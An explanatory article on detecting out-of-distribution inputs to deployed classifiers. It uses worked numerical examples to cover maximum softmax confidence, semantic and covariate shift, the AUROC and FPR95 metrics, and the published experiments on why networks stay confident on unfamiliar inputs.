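# Using top-k predictions and confidence distributions to detect out-of-distribution inputs in deployed classifiers

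## Classifier outputs and the kinds of unusual input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input that differs from its training data. It comes up most often with classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, for example by naming the kind of food in a photograph or labeling a skin lesion malignant or benign. Developers usually train and test a classifier on examples from one source, so every test input is in-distribution (ID). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark of detection methods, that this "closed-world assumption" is hard to maintain once the model is in use.

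*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one labels it as a dish. A small food classifier with invented numbers is enough to show why.

### From an image to a ranked list of labels

Suppose a classifier with five labels receives a photograph of a pizza. The network computes one raw number per label, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all five results.

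| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.826 |
| Omelette | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.112 |
| Pancake | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.041 |
| Soup | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| Salad | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.006 |

The top-k list holds the k most probable labels in order, so the top-3 list for this photograph is pizza (0.826), omelette (0.112) and pancake (0.041). The highest value, 0.826, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or maximum confidence. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, here about 0.71.

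Nothing in the selfie looks much like food, so suppose that every logit is 3.5 lower than before: 0.5 for pizza, −1.5 for omelette, and so on. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor of about 33, as does their sum, so the division gives the same five probabilities. The classifier therefore labels the selfie as pizza with a confidence of 0.826. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so they don't show whether the evidence for all the labels was weak or strong. Softmax also divides a total probability of 1 among the known labels, with no option for "none of these", so even five equal logits would give each dish 0.2.

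OOD detection tries to supply that missing row from outside. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines the task as deciding when no available label could match the true one, and gives 1 minus the MSP as a baseline estimate of the probability that this has happened. For the selfie, the estimate is 0.174, but this is just the share that softmax gave to the other four dishes and has no built-in connection with selfies. The baseline can only work if networks happen to spread their probability more evenly on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, and the earliest work on maximum confidence examined this question.

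### New classes and new appearances

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, imagine a vehicle's vision system trained to recognise cars by day. A bicycle would be an example of semantic shift, because the system has no label for its class. A car at night would be an example of covariate shift, because it looks unfamiliar even though the system has learned its class.

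Their formal version divides an image's attributes into semantic attributes, which determine its category, and covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the category. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the semantic attributes between training and use, and covariate shift is the corresponding change in the covariate attributes. Many papers define the two shifts with probabilities instead. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation of label to input, p(y|x), stays the same. Semantic shift is usually defined the opposite way, with p(y|x) changing and p(x) staying roughly the same. This is hard to take literally, since photographs of bicycles and photographs of cars come from different distributions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in the inputs. The definitions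 based on attributes are safer to use.

Semantic shift is also studied in a separate literature on open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test, in which researchers train a classifier on K of the N classes in a dataset and then test it on all N. For example, they might train it on six of the ten handwritten digits and check whether its scores can be used to detect the other four. The handwriting looks the same throughout, so only the classes are new.

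Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how far they are from the training data. In OpenOOD, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, near-OOD data include CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and far-OOD data include handwritten digits. Whether an image is OOD depends on the label list as much as on the image. OpenOOD excludes 1,207 images from another near-OOD set because they show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. The Places test set has long been used as OOD data for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of it overlaps with ImageNet's classes.

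"Near" and "far" are rough terms, and studies use them differently. Both are based on the assumption that inputs closer to the training data are harder to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on images of skin lesions, which are reddish, and then tested it on photographs marked with ink. A detector that measures distance from the training examples in the network's internal features caught red ink much better than black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

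### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A low confidence value has several possible causes, and a high one is no guarantee of anything. The outputs below are again invented.

| Case | Example | Possible output | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID input | A clear photograph of a pizza | Pizza 0.83, omelette 0.11 | Give the label |
| Ambiguous ID input | Something flat and yellow that could be either of two dishes | Omelette 0.49, pancake 0.46 | Offer both labels or ask for another picture |
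| ID input classified wrongly | A clear photograph of a pizza | Omelette 0.80, pizza 0.15 | Withhold the label, if anything reveals the error |
| OOD input from a new class | A selfie | Almost anything, including pizza 0.83 | Withhold the label |

Misclassification detection means distinguishing correct from wrong predictions on in-distribution (ID) inputs. It is a different task from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and a system that is good at one can be poor at the other, even though both often use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their score.

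Ambiguous inputs cause the most trouble in practice, because low confidence is the correct output for them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It lies in the data, so more training examples will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. A softmax layer can learn to express overlap between classes because the training set contains examples from the overlapping region. It has no examples to learn from in regions the training set doesn't cover, and the same paper notes that softmax by itself fails to lower its confidence there.

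*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones that have several plausible labels. The researchers used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs and measured entropy, which is high when the probability spreads evenly over the labels and low when one label takes nearly all of it. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones but did not reliably identify the clothing, because different models trained on the same data could give the same picture low, middling or high entropy. The researchers also used entropy to choose which examples a person should label next, from a pool in which ambiguous digits outnumbered clean ones sixty to one. Accuracy peaked at 50%, whereas choosing examples by a measure of unfamiliarity taken from inside the network brought a classifier to 70%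 with 240 labelled examples.

Those were small networks and toy images, but the objection does not depend on size. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the same argument for road scenes, that high entropy may indicate an ambiguous ID input, so entropy reliably indicates OOD data only where there are no ambiguous inputs.

### When to answer and when to withhold a label

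In a semantic shift, the correct label is not on the classifier's list, so any answer would be wrong and the classifier should give none. In a covariate shift, such as a car seen at night, the correct label is still on the list, so a system that refuses to label the car may well discard a correct answer. *ClusterMine* therefore describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift, which is the majority view.

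The survey by Yang and colleagues defines OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition can include images whose correct label is one the model already knows. In medical imaging, where a mistake can cause serious harm, designers may want predictions only for images that closely match the training data. Anthony and colleagues take this position for their skin photographs. The ink marks and colour charts did not change the diagnosis, so the shift was purely covariate, but the classifier's accuracy fell substantially, and nobody can collect training images with every kind of clutter a clinic might produce.

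The disagreement also affects how researchers score detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its detector on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes, and counts flagging them as a success. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on a "full-spectrum" benchmark that treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, so flagging them is an error. Readers who compare detection rates across papers need to check which convention each paper uses. For a deployed system, the sensible test is whether the classifier still labels the shifted inputs correctly, and a few hundred labelled examples from the new conditions are usually enough to find out.

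### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

An OOD score is a number that a detector assigns to each input, with higher values meaning more like the training data. The MSP is one such score. A threshold turns it into a decision: accept the inputs at or above the threshold and flag the rest. Take five ID and five OOD inputs with these scores:

- ID: 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.83, 0.55
- OOD: 0.92, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30

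A threshold of 0.80 accepts four of the five ID inputs and flags the one at 0.55, which is a false alarm. It also accepts the OOD input at 0.92. One wrongly accepted input out of five is a false-acceptance rate of 20%.

To compare detectors, researchers fix the share of ID inputs that the threshold must accept, usually at 95%, and report the false-acceptance rate at that threshold. At 95%, this rate is called FPR95, where FPR stands for false positive rate. "Positive" means ID here, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, rather than a false alarm. In the example, accepting four of the five ID inputs gives only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 0.55 to accept all five. Three OOD inputs, those at 0.92, 0.70 and 0.60, are then accepted too, so the FPR95 is 60%.

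The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The ID scores 0.98 and 0.95 each exceed all five OOD scores, 0.90 and 0.83 each exceed four, and 0.55 exceeds two, so the ID input scores higher in 20 pairs and the AUROC is 80%. Chance is 50%, but AUROC can fall below that. In one of the skin-lesion experiments by Anthony and colleagues, maximum confidence had an AUROC of only about 45% against images with colour charts, so the charts tended to raise the score.

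The two measures can give different impressions of the same detector. An AUROC of 80% sounds respectable, but an FPR95 of 60% means that the detector accepts most OOD inputs. This is due to a single ID input that scored 0.55. If it had scored 0.80, the AUROC would have risen only to 88%, while the FPR95 would have fallen to 20%. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in real use, which matters a lot when choosing a threshold.

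A good score also does not identify the kind of shift that triggered it. Wang and colleagues measured the maximum confidence of a ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. This score had an AUROC of 80% against an easier set of new classes, 75% against a harder set, and 81% against artistic renditions of classes the network already knew. Low confidence therefore flagged known classes in a new style about as readily as unknown classes, although the two situations call for opposite responses.

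A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the ID inputs it labels with confidence 0.8 are labeled correctly. Calibration applies only to ID data, so a perfectly calibrated food classifier may still label a selfie as pizza with confidence 0.83.

### Judging one input and judging a stream

All the decisions so far concern a single input, and the system has to make them before it shows the user a label. An operator can also compare the distribution of confidences and labels over a day or a week with those on ID data. Suppose the food classifier's average confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.79 over ten thousand photographs. A confidence of 0.79 on a single photograph is unremarkable, but a drop of that size in the average of so many is very unlikely to be chance. A new phone camera or a newly popular dish might have caused it.

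Some changes are visible only across many inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes label shift, in which the frequencies of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, people photograph more soup in winter, but each picture is still an ordinary in-distribution input, so a detector that examines them one at a time will correctly accept them all.

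The stream of inputs can also help a detector decide whether a single input is out-of-distribution. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies small batches that mix known and unknown classes under the same covariate shift, such as a change in the weather. On its ImageNet-based benchmark, detectors that rely on training-data statistics fell to an AUROC of around 50%, because the shift moved known and unknown classes alike away from those statistics. The paper's method, DART, tracks the stream as it changes and scored at least nine percentage points higher than existing methods under the shift.

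## Maximum confidence as a detector

The simplest OOD detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) itself as the score. If zₖ is the logit for class k, the score of an input x is

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the detector flags x when this value falls below a cut-off. *Igeood* (2022), which proposes a more elaborate detector, writes its baseline in essentially this form. The method needs no retraining, no OOD examples and nothing from the network except its output.

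### Setting it up

An operator first runs the classifier on ID inputs that it did not see in training, say 2,000 food photographs, and records the MSP of each. Training images would give a cut-off that is too high, because a network is usually more confident on examples it has already fitted. The operator then sorts the 2,000 values and chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate. For 5%, the cut-off goes just above the 100th lowest value. If the cut-off is 0.58, a photograph with a top confidence of 0.50 is flagged, but the selfie classified as pizza with confidence 0.826 is not. The held-out photographs let the operator set the false-alarm rate on ID data, but not predict how many OOD inputs the cut-off will catch.

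Rounding can erase the differences between highly confident predictions. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and once the top logit leads the others by about 17, the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1. All such inputs then get the same score, although their logits differ. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on a vision transformer, a type of image network, classifying CIFAR-10. The MSP's AUROC for separating the network's correct answers from its wrong ones was 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. Rounding had little effect on older convolutional networks, which were less confident. The paper recommends converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them all by a constant first.

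### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. According to Salehi and colleagues, they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and established the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD data. *VOLTA* (2026) still calls the MSP the simplest and most widely used baseline.

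Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum confidence as a detector on images, text and speech. They used networks typical for the time, including one with three fully connected layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), a 40-layer residual network for the CIFAR photographs, and a linear classifier on averaged word vectors for film reviews. The table shows some of their results.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean MSP on OOD inputs | AUROC |
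|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Typeset characters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
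| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 47% | 95% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

Every AUROC was statistically significantly above chance, but the values varied widely, and the kind of task doesn't predict them well. In both the newsgroup and Reuters tests, the classifier is trained on some subjects and the others appear only at test time, yet the AUROCs were 75% and 95%.

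The table also mixes the two kinds of shift. Scenes and held-out newsgroups are new classes. The newswire classifier labels each word with its part of speech, and those labels are the same for weblogs, so the shift there is covariate. It is also mild, since Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the weblogs as atypically close to the training data. The AUROC of 61% on weblogs is poor for detecting unfamiliar text, but this may be harmless if the tagger still labels the words correctly.

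In their speech experiments, they mixed recordings with background noise from places such as airports and restaurants. The noise more than doubled the recogniser's errors, and the MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98% or more. They then tried a different network whose error rate rose only from 29.7% on the clean test set to 30.4% on distorted speech. With that network, the AUROC ranged from 68% to 94% depending on the background noise. The MSP depends on the same logits as the label, so a change in the input that hardly affects the classification may hardly affect the score either.

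To catch such changes, Hendrycks and Gimpel added an abnormality module to the network, which tries to reconstruct the input and learns to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. It raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on the second speech network and from 93% to 100% on MNIST. Their paper therefore both introduced the baseline and gave evidence that it could be beaten, although the module requires extra training and distorted examples.

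The researchers also had to drop the logit for the speech recogniser's extra "blank" label before computing the softmax, because the recogniser predicted that label with high confidence at most moments of any recording, normal or not. A deployed classifier with a catch-all label such as "background" could have the same problem.

They also tried scoring inputs by the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which is zero when all labels are equally probable. The AUROCs of this score were highly correlated with those of the MSP. The divergence is closely related to entropy, one of several scores that use the whole output vector.

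### Reading a confidence and ranking by it

The result for Gaussian noise looks contradictory. The MNIST classifier labelled pure noise as one digit or another with an average confidence of 91%, which anyone would read as near certainty. Yet the same confidences separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. Both figures can be true because the classifier was more confident still on real digits. Five invented inputs of each kind reproduce the effect:

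- ID: 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.990, 0.930
- OOD: 0.980, 0.970, 0.920, 0.860, 0.800

The OOD confidences average 0.906, and a developer who set the cut-off at 0.80 would accept all ten inputs. But the four highest ID values each exceed all five OOD values, and the fifth, 0.930, exceeds three of them, so the ID input scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 92%. A cut-off of 0.985 would flag every OOD input and only one ID input, but a developer would need to see the ID values first to choose it.

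Hendrycks and Gimpel drew this distinction. They warned that the probability is misleading "when viewed in isolation", but that statistics collected on correct or ID examples often suffice to detect an abnormal one. The second claim is about rank. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and, as *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) notes, applying a monotone function to them does not change it. Squaring all ten confidences above would lower the OOD average from 0.906 to 0.825 and leave the AUROC at 92%. Rescaling the logits before the softmax, however, can alter the order of the inputs, because it changes each input's MSP by an amount that depends on all of that input's logits.

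Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for ranking inputs. A classifier that gave every ID input a confidence of 0.9 and was right on 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for ranking those inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) states that calibration metrics "do not measure ranking quality".

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports confidence on both ID and OOD data, which makes the two easier to compare. The networks were trained normally, and the OOD inputs were handwritten letters (EMNIST) or photographed house numbers (SVHN).

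| Training data | Mean MSP, ID | OOD inputs | Mean MSP, OOD | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | Letters | 0.821 | 88% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | House numbers | 0.800 | 85% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | House numbers | 0.570 | 71% | 87% |

The CIFAR-100 network had the worst detection of the three, although its confidence on OOD inputs was by far the lowest. Its average confidence on ID images was only 0.751, so low values were not unusual. The gap between the ID and OOD averages isn't enough to judge detection either, since it is 0.17 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and largest for CIFAR-100, at 0.18. Detection depends on how much the two distributions overlap, and the CIFAR-100 network's ID confidences were presumably spread over a wide range. This is why the procedure keeps the whole list of held-out values, and why a cut-off can't be carried over from one classifier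 to another.

Not every network averages 91% confidence on noise. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues averaged just 46%, and its confidence separated noise from digits almost perfectly. They used a different architecture, blurred the noise and rescaled its contrast, and trained with a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. Their CIFAR-10 network, though, averaged 83% on noise.

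Classifiers are not trained to rank unfamiliar inputs lower, but *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* proposes two reasons why they should. The first is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. An input without those features tends to produce weaker activations in the last layers, and therefore logits that are closer together. Halving every logit in the pizza example would reduce the MSP from 0.826 to 0.553.

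The second reason is that training tends to spread the classes evenly around the space of penultimate features, which leaves a larger region between them where confidence is low and an unfamiliar input can land. In a test of this explanation, small networks learned to classify three kinds of digit, with the final layer's weights either frozen in various arrangements or left free to learn. All of them reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the learned one gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing. High accuracy on known classes therefore doesn't guarantee that the MSP will work as a detector. Both reasons describe tendencies, and networks still often give unfamiliar inputs very high confidence.

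### Errors on known classes

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the MSP to detect misclassifications, with correctly classified test inputs in place of ID data and misclassified ones in place of OOD data.

| Test data | Error rate | Mean MSP on errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

AUROCs on text were similar, from 82% for film reviews to 96% for newswire. Because errors are rare, a high AUROC can be misleading, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged inputs that are errors, averaged over possible cut-offs. For MNIST it was 48%, far better than the 1.7% from flagging at random, but about half of the flagged digits would still have been labelled correctly.

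In theory, the MSP should do well at this task. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains that misclassified ID inputs lie where classes overlap and no class has a high probability. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, no other score catches more wrong predictions at the same false-alarm rate. The proof applies to telling correct predictions from wrong ones, so it doesn't extend to detecting OOD inputs.

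An operator can't tell from a low MSP which of the two problems has occurred. On MNIST, misread digits and Omniglot characters both had an average confidence of 86%. A classifier may split the probability between two labels because the input lies between two known classes, or because it belongs to neither but has some features of both, and the MSP can be the same in each case. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the first label uncertainty and the second OOD uncertainty. They compared ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, which are ID but naturally ambiguous, with images of new classes. Logit-based scores, including the MSP, separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

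Whether this matters depends on what the system does with an alarm. If it withholds the label, catching both problems with one score is an advantage, since neither label should reach the user. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues argue that the usual OOD tests are misguided, because they reward a detector for accepting ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. When they counted wrong predictions from every source, no published method they tested beat MSP across the whole range, though some did better on obviously different new classes. But an operator who wants to send ambiguous photographs back for a retake and collect new dishes for the next training run has to separate the two.

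*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores with separate cut-offs, and accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is in-distribution (ID) and the other indicates that the label is right. Using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both would gain nothing, because an input that passes the higher cut-off always passes the lower one. Pairing the MSP with a dedicated out-of-distribution (OOD) score helped clearly on far-OOD inputs but only slightly on near-OOD ones. Replacing the MSP outright is risky, because *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that methods that detect OOD inputs better than the MSP often did worse than it when the system also had to reject its own errors on known classes.

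## Why maximum confidence is not enough

An unfamiliar input can get a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) for two reasons. One is geometric and applies to inputs very far from the training data. The other comes from what a classifier learns when it is trained only to tell its own classes apart, and it applies to ordinary pictures of things outside those classes.

### Confidence far from the training data

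Many neural networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues used this fact to prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost any straight line leading away from the origin.

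1. Multiply every value of an input by a growing number t. The input then travels outward along a ray.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one can never come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit for class k is aₖt + bₖ, where the slope aₖ and the constant bₖ no longer change.
4. The class with the largest slope pulls further ahead of the others as t grows. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

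The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in every direction within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

If a classifier has two classes with slopes 2 and 1 and constants of zero, the logits at distance 10 are 20 and 10, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995.

| Distance t | Logits | MSP | MSP after dividing the logits by 10 |
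|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 6 and 3 | 0.953 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 200 and 100 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

The last column shows temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, which divides all the logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at every distance, but the confidence returns to its original value at ten times the distance. The constants bₖ matter even less. If the second class's constant were 5 higher than the first's, the gap at distance 10 would still be 5 and the MSP 0.993.

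Radial basis function networks don't behave this way. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that each peak at a training example and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all its labels nearly equal probability far from the training data, so a five-dish classifier would give each dish about 0.2. They had no similar guarantee for ordinary deep networks and called finding one a very important open problem.

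### What limited pixel values change

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a ray leaves the set of valid images after a short distance, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers. To measure how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise, searched for the smallest multiplier that pushed a network's confidence to 99.9%, and clipped the multiplied images back to the valid range.

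| Training data | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping barely helped. The clipped images are valid but peculiar, because a multiplier of 8.1 turns every value above about 0.12 into 1, which saturates most of the picture. The researchers also searched near noise images for the variation that raised confidence most. They found images on which all four networks had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, and the AUROC against ID images was below 4%. A cut-off on the MSP would accept such images more readily than real ones.

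*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on simple synthetic images, including some like those a faulty camera might produce. A surprising number of detectors performed poorly on them, especially some that worked well on photographs.

A program can easily guard against the literal case of the theorem by checking the range of every input before classifying it. This is worth doing because omitting the usual division of pixel values by 255 makes every value 255 times too large, and a classifier of laboratory measurements may receive a value in the wrong unit, with no natural upper limit to rule it out.

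Hein and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by training networks to spread their probability evenly over the labels on noise images, including the variations they could find that raised confidence most. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 85% to 98%. But for CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC stayed at about 85% and average confidence stayed at 0.764.

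High confidence on new objects therefore needs another explanation, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* looked for in the penultimate features. When the MSP fails to detect an OOD input, the input's features may be far from those of any training example, in a region where the softmax extrapolates confidently, or they may fall among the training features. The paper distinguished these cases by estimating the density of the training features, and found that overlap with the training data accounted for more of the failures than extrapolation did.

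### New classes that share features with known ones

Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain where such overlap comes from. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like. If the features it uses to identify trucks also match some features of a dog, it will confidently label the dog as a truck. They trained a small convolutional network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it dogs. Its confidences on the dogs were nearly the same as on real trucks. The pictures clearly showed dogs, so bad labels were not the cause.

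No score computed from the logits can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features. For example, a hypothetical classifier with two labels, pizza and soup, can separate them with one feature that equals 1 for a dry, round, patterned surface and another that equals 1 for a shiny liquid. Let the pizza logit be four times the first feature and the soup logit four times the second. A pizza then has features 1 and 0, logits 4 and 0, and a confidence of 0.982. A wall clock is also dry, round and patterned, so its features and logits are the same as the pizza's, and so are its confidence and any other score computed from the logits.

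More photographs of pizza and soup would not help, because the two features already separate them perfectly. Adding pancakes to the label list might help, since the network would need to learn more features of pizza, and some of those could exclude clocks. In real networks the overlap is usually partial, and it affects the penultimate features as well as the logits, as Li and colleagues showed with dogs and cats.

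### Which label, or any label at all

Examples like these lie behind the distinction that Li and colleagues draw between label uncertainty, which the MSP measures, and OOD uncertainty. Writing out the probabilities makes the difference visible. For an input x and a label k,

P(x is ID and has label k) = P(x is ID) × P(x has label k, if it is ID)

Every training example is in-distribution (ID), so ordinary training only gives the classifier information about how probable each class is if the input is ID. Its softmax probabilities are estimates of this conditional probability. Suppose a food classifier is given a selfie that has a one in a thousand chance of being a food photograph and that, if it were one, the chance of pizza would be 0.826. The probability that it is an ID photograph of pizza is then about 0.0008, but the classifier still outputs 0.826.

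Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity can each occur without the other. Some ID inputs have high label uncertainty, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Output-based scores separated these photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify the photographs and tested five networks, including a very large one pretrained on images from the internet. On average, the networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet.

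In the opposite case, an OOD input has low label uncertainty. To see how common this is, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks that classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes on OOD images from three sources. One was ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a clean, manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 other classes. The others were Textures, a collection of images of surfaces and patterns, and nature photographs from the website iNaturalist. The table gives the FPR95 of the MSP for three of the networks.

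| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% | 63% |

Across all networks and image sets, the MSP wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images, and the other output-based scores also averaged above 60%. Larger and more modern networks did better, but the largest, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images.

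The most striking failure was on the "Striped" category of Textures, where all the output-based scores performed at about the level of chance. A ResNet-50 was as confident about these images as about ImageNet's own. Shared features could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that some of the images contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had already hand-checked popular OOD test sets, 400 random images from each, and found that about 26% of Textures images contained an object from an ImageNet class. The striped images often showed zebras. Zebra is one of the 1,000 labels, so the test counts a correct, confident "zebra" as an error. Until someone repeats the test without the zebras, the result is weak evidence that networks are overconfident about stripes.

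Contamination of this kind can make a better classifier look worse. One of the supposed OOD images shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer correctly predicted "orange", an ImageNet class, but its high confidence counted as a false acceptance. The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four popular sets, the FPR95 fell substantially for both detectors they tried, in some cases by more than half.

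This objection hardly affects the rest of the evidence from Li and colleagues. Only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images in the survey contained ImageNet objects, and the images in ImageNet-OOD were selected by hand to avoid the problem. The MSP did worse on ImageNet-OOD than on Textures, so mislabelled test images can't account for most of its failures.

### A test on language

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training on the Multi-NLI dataset. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of ID examples. The researchers then tested it on pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and from QNLI, which its makers adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

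| OOD data | FPR95 of the MSP | Range over four output-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% to 95.7% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 82.6% to 88.4% |

The QNLI figure is above 92% in the paper's main text, but the values in its table, shown here, are lower. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, since it would accept ID and OOD inputs equally often. So the scores were no better than random on SNLI and only slightly better on QNLI.

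The SNLI result may not be a failure. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and a caption can entail or contradict a sentence just as a passage of fiction can. The shift is covariate because it is in the source and style of the text. BART's accuracy on SNLI would settle the question, since low accuracy with high confidence would be a failure.

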